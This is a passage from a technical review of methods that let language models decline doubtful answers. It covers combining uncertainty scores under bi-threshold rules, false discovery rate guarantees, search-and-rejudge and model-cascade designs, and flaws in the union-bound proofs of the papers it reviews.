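Taking logarithms turns the product of the likelihood ratios into a sum, which is a reason to add suitably transformed scores. Heng and Soh propose such linear combinations for classifiers and state a lemma in support. They allow each score to be any monotonic transformation of its likelihood ratio, but the lemma needs logarithms. For example, ratios of 4 and 1 have the same product as ratios of 2 and 2, but their sums are 5 and 4, so adding the raw ratios would rank the two pairs differently.

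Setting a separate cut-off for each score (a corner) can return almost as many answers as setting one cut-off for their sum. Suppose both scores are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the chance that an answer is right is the average of its two scores, and the user accepts an FDR of 25%. A threshold on one score can't meet that target unless it returns no answers. The best corner sets both cut-offs at 0.5 and returns 25% of answers. Requiring the scores to total at least 1.25 returns 28%. Most of the benefit in this example comes from using a second score, and using the sum instead of a corner adds three percentage points.

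The corner has no advantage in the ten-answer example either. Returning every answer whose two scores add up to at least 1.3 gives the same six right answers and no wrong ones. Once the user has chosen the weights for the sum, the search has only one threshold to find, so it needs 104 error-free answers instead of 149.

Separate cut-offs on the two scores work better than a cut-off on their weighted sum when one low score is enough to make an answer suspect. Suppose two wrong answers score (1.0, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.0), and a right one scores (0.6, 0.6). Cut-offs of 0.5 on both scores keep only the right answer. Any weighted sum with positive weights ranks at least one of the wrong answers above the right one, so no cut-off on the sum can keep only the right answer.

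*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) describes a similar problem in image classification, where a system should reject both misclassified images and images of a kind it was not trained on. The second score helps detect unfamiliar images but is little help in identifying which familiar ones the classifier gets wrong. Giving it more weight in a sum therefore improves the detection of unfamiliar images but worsens the separation of right from wrong predictions on familiar ones. Multiplying the scores has a different drawback, because adding a constant to one of them can change the ranking. For example, the pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5) have products of 0.18 and 0.20, but adding 1 to each second score changes the products to 1.08 and 0.60.

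A corner rule, which gives each score its own cut-off, can select the same sets of answers after any strictly increasing transformation of a score, because the cut-off can be transformed in the same way. This is useful for conditional probability, which many systems store as a logarithm. A user who adds scores has to decide whether to add the probability or its logarithm, and the two choices can rank answers differently.

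The cut-off on one score can also depend on the other. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives an optimal rule of this kind for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The rule compares the classifier's highest class probability with a measure of how typical the input is, so the confidence required varies from one input to the next. If the penalty attached to unfamiliar inputs is zero, it becomes Chow's rule, which uses a single fixed cut-off on confidence.

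For a language model, the user could learn the combination from labelled answers. Logistic regression, for instance, estimates the log-odds that an answer is right as a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂, and a more flexible model could learn a corner if one fit the data. Franc and colleagues give two methods for learning such a score for an already trained classifier. They prove that both methods are Fisher consistent, roughly meaning that they would recover the correct ranking with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

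The user then runs an ordinary single-threshold search on the learned score. The answers used to learn the weights must be separate from the calibration set, because the bound assumes that the score does not depend on the answers it is tested on. With few labels, the loss from this split could outweigh the reduction from 149 to 104.

A learned score may also work less well on new kinds of question, as Terven and colleagues' selector did on NQ-Open. Its stricter cut-off of 0.85 should limit errors to 15% of answers. At that cut-off, it answered only 4.3% of the NQ-Open questions, and 33.8% of those answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% on TriviaQA.

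## Do two scores do better than one in experiments?

Lee and colleagues ran three versions of SGen-Semi, their semi-supervised method. One sets a threshold on conditional probability and another on self-consistency. The full version fits both rules and the bi-threshold rule, then chooses among the three automatically.

The main test used the Natural Questions answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, two models from 2023, with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.02. A second test used GPT-3.5-Turbo on the part of QA2D that comes from SQuAD, a set of questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages, with ε = 0.15. The table gives the selection efficiency of each version.

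| Model and questions | Conditional probability alone | Self-consistency alone | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Natural Questions | 28.3% (target not certified) | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| Alpaca-7B, Natural Questions | 15.8% (target not certified) | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, SQuAD | 86.1% | 21.6% | 85.0% |

The automatic choice came close to the better single score in all three rows but answered fewer questions, by 4.4 percentage points in the first row, 0.3 in the second and 1.1 in the third. Some loss is expected because searching over more rules leaves a smaller failure probability for each test.

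In return, the user doesn't have to know which score is better. Choosing self-consistency based on the Natural Questions results would have lowered the share of SQuAD questions answered by 64.5 percentage points compared with conditional probability. But conditional probability gave no certified rule for Natural Questions. The automatic choice was never more than 4.4 points behind the better score.

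Lee and colleagues don't explain why the better score changes. One difference is that the SQuAD target was probably easy to reach. Conditional probability returned 86.1% of the answers, and about 11% of those were wrong. Even if every declined answer was wrong, GPT-3.5-Turbo's error rate with no threshold was at most 23.5%, and it may have been below the 15% target. Conditional probability could then return most answers without ranking them especially well, but this doesn't explain why self-consistency returned so few.

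The two uncertified efficiencies, 28.3% and 15.8%, are also poor measures of how well conditional probability works as a score. When every test fails, the search keeps halving the share of answers it accepts. The two figures are roughly a quarter and an eighth, so they probably depend more on this halving than on the quality of the score. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the supervised method did certify a threshold on conditional probability, and it answered 64.7% of questions.

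### The average-efficiency measure

Lee and colleagues support the automatic choice with a measure they call average efficiency. For a single-threshold method, this is the mean of its efficiency with conditional probability and with self-consistency. The automatic choice uses both scores, so it has only one result, which is also its average.

On SQuAD, the automatic choice has an efficiency of 85.0%, slightly below the better of the two single-threshold results, 86.1%. The other single-threshold result is 21.6%, which brings the single-threshold average down to 53.8%, 31 points below the automatic choice.

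On Natural Questions, the paper gives no average for the certified single-threshold version because one of its two scores failed to certify the target, so the comparison there is with the simple approach of trusting pseudo-labels. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, this approach has an average efficiency of 60.5%, below the automatic choice's 73.3%. With self-consistency alone, it answered 79.1% of questions, but without a guarantee.

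The average would be the right baseline for a user who picks a score at random. A user with a calibration set can instead try both scores with half of δ each, as suggested earlier for SGen-Sup. Each search would have a larger share of δ than in the three-way choice, and the user would probably have picked the better score in all three rows.

Lee and colleagues do not report this two-way choice. That comparison would show whether the bi-threshold rule adds anything, because the two procedures differ mainly in whether that rule is available.

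### Which rule did the algorithm choose?

The tables have no separate result for the bi-threshold rule, and Lee and colleagues do not report which of the three rules the algorithm chose. However, the results in each row are enough to eliminate one of the three.

On Natural Questions, a threshold on conditional probability failed every test even with all of δ. The automatic choice gives it only a third of δ, which raises every bound, so it must fail again on the same data. The algorithm selects a rule that meets the target if there is one, so it selected either self-consistency alone or the bi-threshold rule. On SQuAD, the automatic choice returned 85.0% of the answers. Self-consistency alone returned only 21.6%, so the algorithm must have selected either conditional probability alone or the bi-threshold rule.

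If the algorithm chose the bi-threshold rule in any row, that rule returned fewer answers than the better single threshold. If it chose a single threshold, the row has no result for the bi-threshold rule. The bi-threshold rule could have returned more answers in that row, because the algorithm selects the rule with the highest bound, not the highest efficiency. The experiments are therefore evidence for trying several scores, but they don't show whether requiring an answer to pass two thresholds is better than requiring it to pass one.

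Lee and colleagues could settle this with their existing data by running the bi-threshold rule alone, with all of δ, and reporting its efficiency and its two cut-offs. A very low cut-off on one score would mean that the rule was in practice a single threshold on the other.

### How far the errors were below the target

The reported error rates seem to be wrong answers as a share of all test questions, including those the model declined. The sizes of the test sets support this reading.

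GPT-3.5-Turbo's test set has 919 questions, a fifth of its 4,595 labelled answers. An efficiency of 0.7334 means that SGen-Semi answered 674 of these questions. No whole number of errors among 674 answers gives the printed rate of 0.1589, since 107 errors give 0.1588 and 108 give 0.1602. But 146 errors among all 919 questions give a rate that rounds to 0.1589. SGen-Semi's other five printed rates on Natural Questions also match a whole number of errors only when divided by all the test questions. The table shows the counts this implies.

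| Model and version | Answers returned | Wrong among them | FDR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, conditional probability | 260 | 56 | 21.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, self-consistency | 714 | 164 | 23.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, automatic choice | 674 | 146 | 21.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, conditional probability | 233 | 53 | 22.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, self-consistency | 472 | 103 | 21.8% |
| Alpaca-7B, automatic choice | 468 | 101 | 21.6% |

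The error rates are between 2.0 and 3.5 points below the target, a normal margin for a bound that must allow for chance. On SQuAD, the same correction raises the automatic choice's rate from 9.2% to 10.8%, 4.2 points below the 15% target.

The automatic choice also withheld some right answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it returned 40 fewer answers than self-consistency alone, and 18 fewer wrong ones, so the user lost 22 right answers out of 550. With Alpaca-7B, the user lost two right answers. These figures appear to come from a single split of the data, because averages over several splits would rarely match whole numbers. A difference of four answers between two rules could easily reverse on another split.

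Lee and colleagues also repeated the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment on 100 random splits and plotted the error rates from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. For the certified methods, the 98th percentile is below 25%. If the plot uses the same kind of rate as the tables, this is a weak check, because with 73.3% of questions answered, errors on 25% of all questions would mean that 34% of the returned answers were wrong.

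### Testing four scores together

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine four scores in a different way. For each question, the model writes 20 answers, and the method decides whether the question is one on which the model tends to go wrong. All four scores measure uncertainty, so high values are a warning, the reverse of the scores used so far:

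- semantic entropy, described earlier
- alpha semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning with a different algorithm
- the spectral eigenvalue score, which links the samples in a graph according to how similar they are and roughly counts the separate groups
- lexical similarity, which measures how many words the samples share, with little overlap as the warning sign

The scores have different scales, so the method first converts each one to a p-value, which measures how unusual the score would be for a question the model gets right. The calibration set contains only questions the model gets right. If m of its n questions score at least as high as the new question, the p-value is (m + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if 19 of 1,000 calibration questions have a semantic entropy at least as high as the new question's, the p-value is 20/1,001, or about 0.02.

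The method then sorts the four p-values from lowest to highest and compares them with four rising cut-offs: c/4, c/2, 3c/4 and c. It flags the question if any p-value is at or below the cut-off in the same position. To flag at most 10% of the questions the model gets right, c is set slightly below 0.048, following the theory. The cut-offs are then about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Two slightly unusual scores can therefore be enough to flag a question when one is not. For example, a question with p-values of 0.02, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 passes, but one with 0.02, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.40 is flagged because its second p-value is below 0.024.

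With two scores, this rule would be close to the bi-threshold rule. A question would pass if both p-values were above c/2 and at least one was above c. The rule would therefore decline questions whose p-values both fall between c/2 and c, which a bi-threshold rule with both thresholds at c/2 would accept.

Li and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversations about a passage. They used four open models from 2023 and 2024, so their experiment doesn't cover current models, and neither does the one by Lee and colleagues. Detection power is the percentage of the questions the model gets wrong that the method flags. The table gives the detection power when the method also flags 10% of the questions the model gets right. Each figure is an average over ten random calibration sets of 1,000 questions.

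| Questions and model | Spectral eigenvalue | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | Alpha semantic entropy | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama-2-13B | 68.1 | 56.7 | 66.2 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 61.1 | 51.5 | 40.0 | 56.3 | 57.2 |
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 50.5 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 65.1 |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 65.4 | 54.5 | 72.8 | 69.2 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B | 85.3 | 80.8 | 29.6 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
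| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 84.8 | 75.9 | 45.0 | 77.8 | 81.7 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.9 | 80.8 | 57.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89.5 | 86.6 | 45.2 | 90.4 | 90.9 |

The combination is the best method in three of the eight rows, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. In the other five, it is 0.4 to 4.4 points below the best single score. Averaged over the eight rows, it detects 76.1%, compared with 75.4% for the spectral eigenvalue score, which has the highest average of any single score. Choosing the best single score separately for each row would give 77.6%.

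As in the experiments with SGen-Semi, the main benefit of combining two scores is avoiding a bad choice of score. The improvements that Li and colleagues emphasize, about 14 points on CoQA and 30 on TriviaQA, are over the worst score in each row. On TriviaQA the worst score is always lexical similarity, which a user could have tested on labelled questions and dropped.

The combination looks stronger when measured by AUC, leading by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in six of the eight rows. AUC covers every possible cut-off, including ones at which the model would decline half of the questions it gets right. A user needs only one cut-off, so detection power at a fixed setting is the more useful measure.

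### A gain on mixed questions

The combination had its clearest advantage when Li and colleagues merged the two question sets and calibrated on 3,000 questions. It detected 81.7% with Llama-2-13B, 81.0% with Llama-3.1-8B and 84.2% with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about three points more each time than the best single score, which detected 78.5%, 78.2% and 80.9%. With Mistral-7B, the combination again detected less than the best single score, at 69.9% compared with 73.1%.

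A likely reason is that the scores work well on different kinds of questions. Lexical similarity was the best score for two models on CoQA and the worst for every model on TriviaQA. When all the questions are of one kind, the user can pick the score that works best on that kind. With a mixture, any single score will be weak on some of the questions, and the other scores can partly compensate. Many deployed systems receive mixed questions, so this is a better argument for combining scores than the results on each set alone.

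These results fix the share of right answers that the system declines, whereas selective generation fixes the FDR. To convert one to the other, let w be the share of questions the model gets wrong, D the detection power and F the share of right answers declined. Then

FDR = w(1 − D) / [w(1 − D) + (1 − w)(1 − F)].

Suppose the model gets two thirds of the merged questions wrong, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' counts. With Llama-2-13B and F = 0.1, the FDR is then 32.3% for the best single score and 28.9% for the combination. Both rules return 90% of the right answers, but the combination returns fewer wrong ones. The improvement is useful, but 28.9% is still above the 25% target that Lee and colleagues used.

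The labels probably make all four scores look better than they are. A question counts as correct only if at least 18 of the model's 20 sampled answers are similar enough in wording to the reference answer. If half of the samples are right and half are wrong, the question counts as a failure, and the samples also disagree, which is what the scores detect. A user who returns one answer per question needs to know whether that answer is right, which is harder to predict.

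All four scores also miss mistakes that the model repeats in every sample. Conditional probability and self-consistency differ more from each other, so combining a pair like that might help more. Testing this would require comparing the bi-threshold rule by itself with each single threshold at the same FDR target.

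## What can a second threshold do besides blocking an answer?

Under the bi-threshold rule, the system declines if either score is low. In other designs, when the score misses the first threshold, the system does more work, such as searching the web or calling another model, and uses a second threshold to decide whether to accept the new result. If the first threshold is fixed, the second can only add answers in these designs, whereas it can only remove them under the bi-threshold rule.

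### Searching the web before giving up

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this idea to language models used as judges. The judge receives a factual question and another model's answer, but no reference answer, and outputs "True" or "False". An error here means a wrong verdict, so marking a wrong answer "False" is not an error.

The system works in four steps:

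1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. Its uncertainty U₁ is the entropy of the probabilities of "True" and "False", so a lower score means more confidence.
2. If U₁ is at most t₁, the system returns this verdict.
3. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The new verdict has uncertainty U₂.
4. If U₂ is at most t₂, the system returns the second verdict. Otherwise, it abstains and leaves the case for a person.

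In one example, the question is which North African country has a plain green flag, and the proposed answer is Chad. Qwen3-14B first judged this correct and described Chad's flag as solid green. The search results described Libya's former flag, and the second verdict was "False". But the system searches only when the first verdict is uncertain, so if the judge is wrong and U₁ is below t₁, the system returns the wrong verdict without searching.

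To set the thresholds, Badshah and colleagues run both kinds of judgment on every calibration case. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts, m, and the wrong ones among them, w:

m = #{U₁ ≤ t₁} + #{U₁ > t₁ and U₂ ≤ t₂}

w = #{U₁ ≤ t₁, first verdict wrong} + #{U₁ > t₁, U₂ ≤ t₂, second verdict wrong}

Each accepted case counts once because it can be in only one term of a sum. The binomial upper bound for w errors among m verdicts therefore applies to the whole system. Among the threshold pairs whose bound is at most ε, the algorithm picks the one with the largest m.

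Suppose 400 of 1,000 calibration cases pass the first threshold, with 40 wrong verdicts, and another 350 pass the second, with 70 wrong. The system accepts 750 verdicts and gets 110 wrong, an error rate of 14.7%. At δ = 0.05, the bound is 17.0%, which meets a 20% target. The second-stage verdicts, which are made after a search, would miss that target on their own, because 20% of them are wrong and their bound is about 24%. A user who sees that a verdict came from the second stage should trust it less than they would based on the overall target.

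Making t₁ stricter can add wrong answers to the output, which a stricter threshold in the bi-threshold rule can never do. A stricter t₁ replaces some first verdicts with second ones, and the second verdict may be wrong where the first was right.

### How much does the search add?

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on answers from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The judges were Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA (questions about entities of varying popularity) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Another model labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The experiments used δ = 0.05 and 100 random splits, each with half of the data for calibration.

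The table shows results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers at a 20% target. The last column gives the error rate of a judge that searches for every question and never abstains, calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Questions | Efficiency without search | Efficiency with search when unsure | FDR with search when unsure | Errors if it always searches and never abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
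| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 18% | 21% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 24% |

The increases are large, but they are relative to a judge that can't search. On TriviaQA and PopQA, a judge that always searched would have met the target without any thresholds. On the other two sets, its error rate was only slightly above 20%, so a single threshold on U₂ might have kept most of its verdicts. The paper has no such baseline, so these results don't show that using two thresholds keeps more verdicts than using one after a search.

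A control experiment also raises doubts about how much the search results contribute. When the second prompt contained no search results, the system still gave verdicts on 57% of the HotpotQA cases, compared with 5% without a second stage and 74% with real results. Most of the increase on HotpotQA therefore came from asking again with a different prompt. Asking the judge whether its first verdict was correct raised efficiency only to 7%. The paper's text contradicts its table by putting the controls without search at 7% or less on this set.

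The gains were smaller for answers from the larger Llama model. On HotpotQA, the same judge went from 27% to 47%. Stricter targets were also hard to meet. At a target of 5%, no judge gave verdicts on more than 21% of the cases in any set, or on more than 1% in NQ-Open.

### Saving searches

The search takes time and money, and the second judgment requires another run of the model. Cases that pass the first threshold need neither. At a 20% target on TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of cases without a search, and Qwen3-4B settled 9%.

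Qwen3-14B could have settled more cases without a search. With no second stage, it met the same target while giving verdicts on at least 84% of the TriviaQA cases. The joint system searches more often because the algorithm chooses the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts, regardless of how many searches that requires.

*BalanceRAG* (2026) adds a limit on retrieval, the step that looks up documents, to a similar question-answering system. It tests a grid of threshold pairs and can require a pair to meet both an error target and a cap on the share of questions answered with retrieval. At a 15% error target, Qwen2.5-7B answered 64.1% of questions alone and 35.8% with retrieval. With a 20% cap on retrieval, these shares changed to 82.6% and 17.3%, so the system used retrieval for about half as many answers and still answered nearly every question.

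Capping retrieval at 50% hurt Qwen2.5-3B more, lowering its selection efficiency from 95.0% to 85.7%. The system answered 47.1% of questions with retrieval, but this figure excludes questions that it declined. If it retrieved documents before declining, as the judging system does, about 61% of questions needed retrieval.

### Passing the question to another model

A system can also send difficult questions to a second model. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) describes a system that returns the first model's answer if its uncertainty is at or below one threshold. Otherwise, a second model answers, and the system returns that answer if its uncertainty is at or below a second threshold. If neither answer meets its threshold, the system abstains.

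They set both thresholds together with SCOPE's condition, (k + 1)/n ≤ ε, where n is now the number of accepted answers from both models and k is the number of those that are wrong. Among the threshold pairs that satisfy it, they choose the one with the largest n. Like SCOPE's guarantee, theirs holds only on average over calibration sets. With 1,700 accepted answers and a 5% target, the condition allows 84 errors, while the binomial bound at δ = 0.05 allows about 70.

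In the experiments, setting each threshold separately at the same target failed to control the error rate of the combined system. A likely reason is that the second model receives only questions the first model was unsure about, which tend to be harder than the full set used to calibrate its threshold. Suppose each threshold gives a 10% FDR on all questions, but 18% of the second model's accepted answers are wrong on the questions it actually receives. If the first model supplies 500 answers and the second supplies 200, the system has 86 errors in 700 answers, or 12.3%.

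On CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone answered 20.3% of questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the second model, the system answered 33.9%, of which Qwen supplied 17.4 points and Llama 16.5. But Llama alone answered 33.4%, only half a percentage point less than the two models together.

The pair probably takes more computation than Llama alone, because Qwen answers every question and Llama still answers the 82.6% that fail the first threshold. If computation is proportional to model size, the pair needs about 20% more.

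With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, the system ran Llama on just over half of the questions and raised efficiency from 50.7% to 51.0%. Across all six targets and both pairs, the combined system returned between 0.1% and 4.1% more correct answers than the better single model. Routing might save computation if the first model settled most questions, but at this strict target it settled just under half.

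*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports a larger gain for a series of Qwen judges, in which each judge passes uncertain cases to a larger one. On TL;DR, a set of text summaries, the series gave verdicts on 78% of cases, compared with 64% for the largest judge alone. The error target was supposed to hold in 90% of runs. It held in 91% to 95% with the paper's two-stage calibration, but in only 64% to 76% without it.

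Some systems use the two thresholds to balance errors against cost. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), a threshold on confidence decides whether a small model passes the question to a larger one. A second threshold, on uncertainty, decides whether the question goes to a human expert. The method minimizes

P(wrong and not sent to a person) + λ_c × average cost + λ_a × P(sent to a person).

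The weights λ_c and λ_a express how much the user minds computing costs and human work. The weighted sum is close to Chow's formulation, with computing costs added. Minimizing it doesn't keep the FDR below a chosen level, because its first term is the error rate over all questions, while the FDR is the error rate over answered questions only.

### Two cut-offs on one score

Two thresholds can also apply to the same score, one to start an action and a lower one to stop it. A thermostat similarly uses separate temperatures for switching the heating on and off, so that it doesn't switch constantly.

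*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule while a vision-language model describes a picture. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Contrastive decoding is meant to prevent this by running the model a second time, for example on a distorted image, and lowering the scores of words that remain likely without good visual evidence. Applying it at every token can spoil descriptions that would have been correct.

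HALMES is a small network that uses the model's attention patterns over recent tokens to estimate the risk that the model is about to invent an object. Contrastive decoding starts after the risk has stayed above the high cut-off for a set number of steps, and stops after the risk has stayed below the low cut-off for a set number of steps. While the risk is between the two cut-offs, contrastive decoding stays on or off as it was.

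Suppose the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.5, one step past a cut-off is enough to switch, and the risk scores are 0.40, 0.62, 0.57, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.48. A single cut-off at 0.6 would switch contrastive decoding on, off, on and off again. With two cut-offs, contrastive decoding switches on at 0.62 and stays on until the score drops to 0.48.

Hu and colleagues choose the pair of thresholds that catches the largest share of risky passages in a validation set while flagging at most 5% of normal ones. In their comparison, with a gap of 0.10 between the thresholds, 31% of descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 41% with no gap. Gaps of 0.05 and 0.15 did worse than no gap, at 45% and 46%. All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests the test used about 100 images, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

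A separate test on 100 images gives better evidence that the timing matters. Averaged over five versions of contrastive decoding, 13.1% of the objects mentioned were invented when the correction ran at every step. The figure was 12.3% with HALMES, which applied the correction at about 70% of steps, and 14.6% when the correction ran at the same share of steps chosen at random. Results on AMBER, another image benchmark, were mixed. With Qwen3-VL-8B, HALMES increased the share of descriptions with invented objects for two of the five versions.

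HALMES adds a slight delay to contrastive decoding, which already requires a second run of the model. Its thresholds limit false alarms on the validation data but give no guarantee about errors in the finished description. The system also never declines to answer.

### Making a claim less specific

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones, a method they call selective abstraction. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and withholding all of it because of one doubtful date would also discard the rest.

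The model writes its full response, splits it into short claims, and states its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a threshold θ, the model writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version that scores above θ, or drops the claim if none does. Finally, the model rewrites the remaining claims as continuous text.

For instance, suppose a model's confidence in Amelia Earhart's birth date is 0.60 for "July 24, 1897", 0.75 for "July 1897" and 0.92 for "1897". With θ = 0.85, the method would replace the full date with "1897". It uses the same cut-off twice, first to find doubtful claims and then to choose their replacements.

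Goren and colleagues also give a real example. Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but such pictures had existed for nearly two decades. The vaguer claim that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets would have been true.

Risk here is the share of claims in the text that lack support, as judged by a model that checks each claim against Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains, and a claim carries more information if it fits fewer people or things. If only risk were measured, a system could score well by writing only vague statements. This risk is not comparable with Lee and colleagues' FDR-E. "Born in 1897" counts as supported here, but it doesn't entail a reference answer that gives the full date, as FDR-E would require.

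In tests with five language models and two sets of long factual texts, replacing doubtful claims balanced risk and coverage better than deleting them, reducing the area under the risk-coverage curve by up to 35.6%. The method needs several extra prompts per response, and more when many claims are doubtful. Goren and colleagues also propose a procedure for choosing θ so that the risk meets a target with high probability.

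The table compares these rules with the bi-threshold rule.

| Rule | Treatment of a doubtful case | What the thresholds control | Extra work at run time | Error guarantee for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores must pass | Decline | FDR of returned answers | A second score for each answer | PAC |
| Search and judge again | New verdict with web results | FDR of verdicts from both stages | A search and a second judgment for uncertain cases | PAC, proved for thresholds fixed in advance |
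| Second model | Another model answers | FDR of answers from both models | A second answer for uncertain questions | On average over calibration sets |
| Two cut-offs on one score | Correction until the risk falls | False alarms on validation data | A small detector at every token, plus the correction | None |
| Less specific claim | A vaguer claim, or none | Share of unsupported claims | Several extra prompts per response | High-probability target for unsupported claims |

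## Does the guarantee hold once the threshold has been chosen from the data?

The binomial upper bound is valid for a threshold that the user fixed before looking at the calibration answers. Most of the methods described so far instead use those answers to search for a threshold, and the search favors thresholds whose error counts are low by luck.

Choosing between just two thresholds can break the guarantee. Suppose the score is useless, so that just over 5% of answers are wrong at every threshold, and the user wants to certify ε = 0.05 with δ = 0.05. The top 59 answers pass if none is wrong, which happens in about 4.8% of calibration sets. The top 93 pass if at most one is wrong, which happens in about 5.0%. Each test alone meets the guarantee, but a user who accepts whichever one passes will certify a bad threshold in about 7.5% of calibration sets. Every further threshold the user tries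 raises this rate.

### Three kinds of guarantee

How much this matters depends on the type of guarantee. LEC and SCOPE limit the FDR on average over calibration sets and offer no PAC guarantee. Suppose nine calibration sets in ten lead to an FDR of 8%, the tenth leads to 28%, and all the resulting systems answer the same share of questions. The average FDR is 10%, so the average guarantee holds at ε = 0.10. The PAC guarantee at δ = 0.05 fails because 10% of calibration sets lead to an FDR above the target, and at most 5% may do so.

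Conformal alignment, the 2024 method by Gui, Jin and Ren that served as a baseline for COIN, controls the errors within a batch of new questions. Its target is

average of (wrong answers returned / answers returned) ≤ ε,

where a batch with no returned answers counts as zero. If a system returns nothing for half of its batches, and 20% of its answers are wrong in each of the others, this average is 10%. But someone who reads one of the returned answers still faces a 20% chance that it is wrong.

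### How many thresholds can a binary search reach?

With three steps and δ = 0.03, each test in the binary search gets a failure probability of 0.01. The table shows a search over seven thresholds, which accept between 100 and 700 answers.

| First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|
| 400 answers: pass | 600 answers: pass | 700 answers |
| 400 answers: pass | 600 answers: fail | 500 answers |
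| 400 answers: fail | 200 answers: pass | 300 answers |
| 400 answers: fail | 200 answers: fail | 100 answers |

Any one calibration set leads to three tests, but the data decide which three, and all seven thresholds are possible.

Lee and colleagues prove their Theorem 1 with a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of the separate tests. They describe the list of tested generators as dependent on the calibration set and point out that its length is always the same. The proof then applies the binomial bound to each entry as if that entry were a fixed generator. The first entry is fixed, but the second is the 600-answer threshold for some calibration sets and the 200-answer threshold for others:

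P(second bound too low) = P(first test passes, bound at 600 too low) + P(first test fails, bound at 200 too low).

Each term on the right is at most 0.01, so this reasoning shows only that the sum is at most 0.02. The third test has four possible thresholds, so its limit is 0.04. The limit over all three tests is 0.07, not 0.03. A ten-step search tree has up to 1,023 nodes, enough to include every threshold in a calibration set of 1,000 answers.

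The true failure rate is probably much closer to 0.03 than to 0.07. For it to reach 0.07, every misleading bound would have to occur in a calibration set where the search tests that threshold. Misleading bounds at 600 are somewhat more likely in such sets, because an unusually low number of errors in the top 400 answers sends the search to 600 and also lowers the count there. But an unusually high number sends the search to 200 and makes a misleadingly low count there less likely.

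Dividing δ by the number of steps is enough if the user fixes the thresholds in advance and the true FDR never falls as the threshold becomes more lenient. A search with perfect information would pass exactly the thresholds that meet the target, so it would follow a single path through the tree. The real search can leave that path in two ways. If it fails a threshold that meets the target, it moves on to stricter thresholds, which all meet the target too. If it passes a threshold that misses the target, the mistake happens at one of the three thresholds on the path. Each has at most a 0.01 chance of causing it, so the total chance is at most 0.03.

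This argument supports the guarantee for the target ε, but not the stronger claim in Theorem 1 that the FDR is at most whatever bound the algorithm returns, including when no threshold meets the target. The argument also fails if a more lenient threshold can lower the FDR, because stricter thresholds are then not always safe. This gap in the proof doesn't show that the guarantee fails on any real set of questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search divides δ in the same way, so the same reasoning applies to it.

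### The price of covering every threshold

A safe fix is to divide δ among all the thresholds the search could reach. With 1,000 calibration answers and ε and δ both at 0.05, this raises the number of error-free answers needed from 104 to 194, as calculated earlier. If 500 answers pass a threshold, the largest number of errors allowed falls from 12 to 7. None of the ten thresholds in the earlier binary search example would then qualify.

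The thresholds also come from the calibration scores, so they are not fixed in advance even when the user tests all of them. Counting only the answers that score strictly above the threshold solves this problem because, given the threshold, those answers are a random sample of answers that pass it. The count leaves out the answer that set the threshold, since it is not part of that random sample.

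The repair tightens the requirement less when the target is loose and labels are plentiful. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, SGen-Sup had 3,676 calibration answers, with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.02. Dividing δ by 3,676 instead of 12 raises the number of error-free answers needed from 23 to 43. At the reported efficiency of 86%, the observed error rate would have to be about 3.3 percentage points below the target instead of 2.3, so Lee and colleagues could have closed the gap by requiring an observed error rate about one percentage point lower.

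Once the guarantee covers all the thresholds, binary search is unnecessary. The method can check every threshold and return the most lenient one that passes, so it doesn't miss a good threshold because an earlier one failed. A user with few labels can choose a coarser list of thresholds in advance. Testing 20 thresholds requires 117 error-free answers.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

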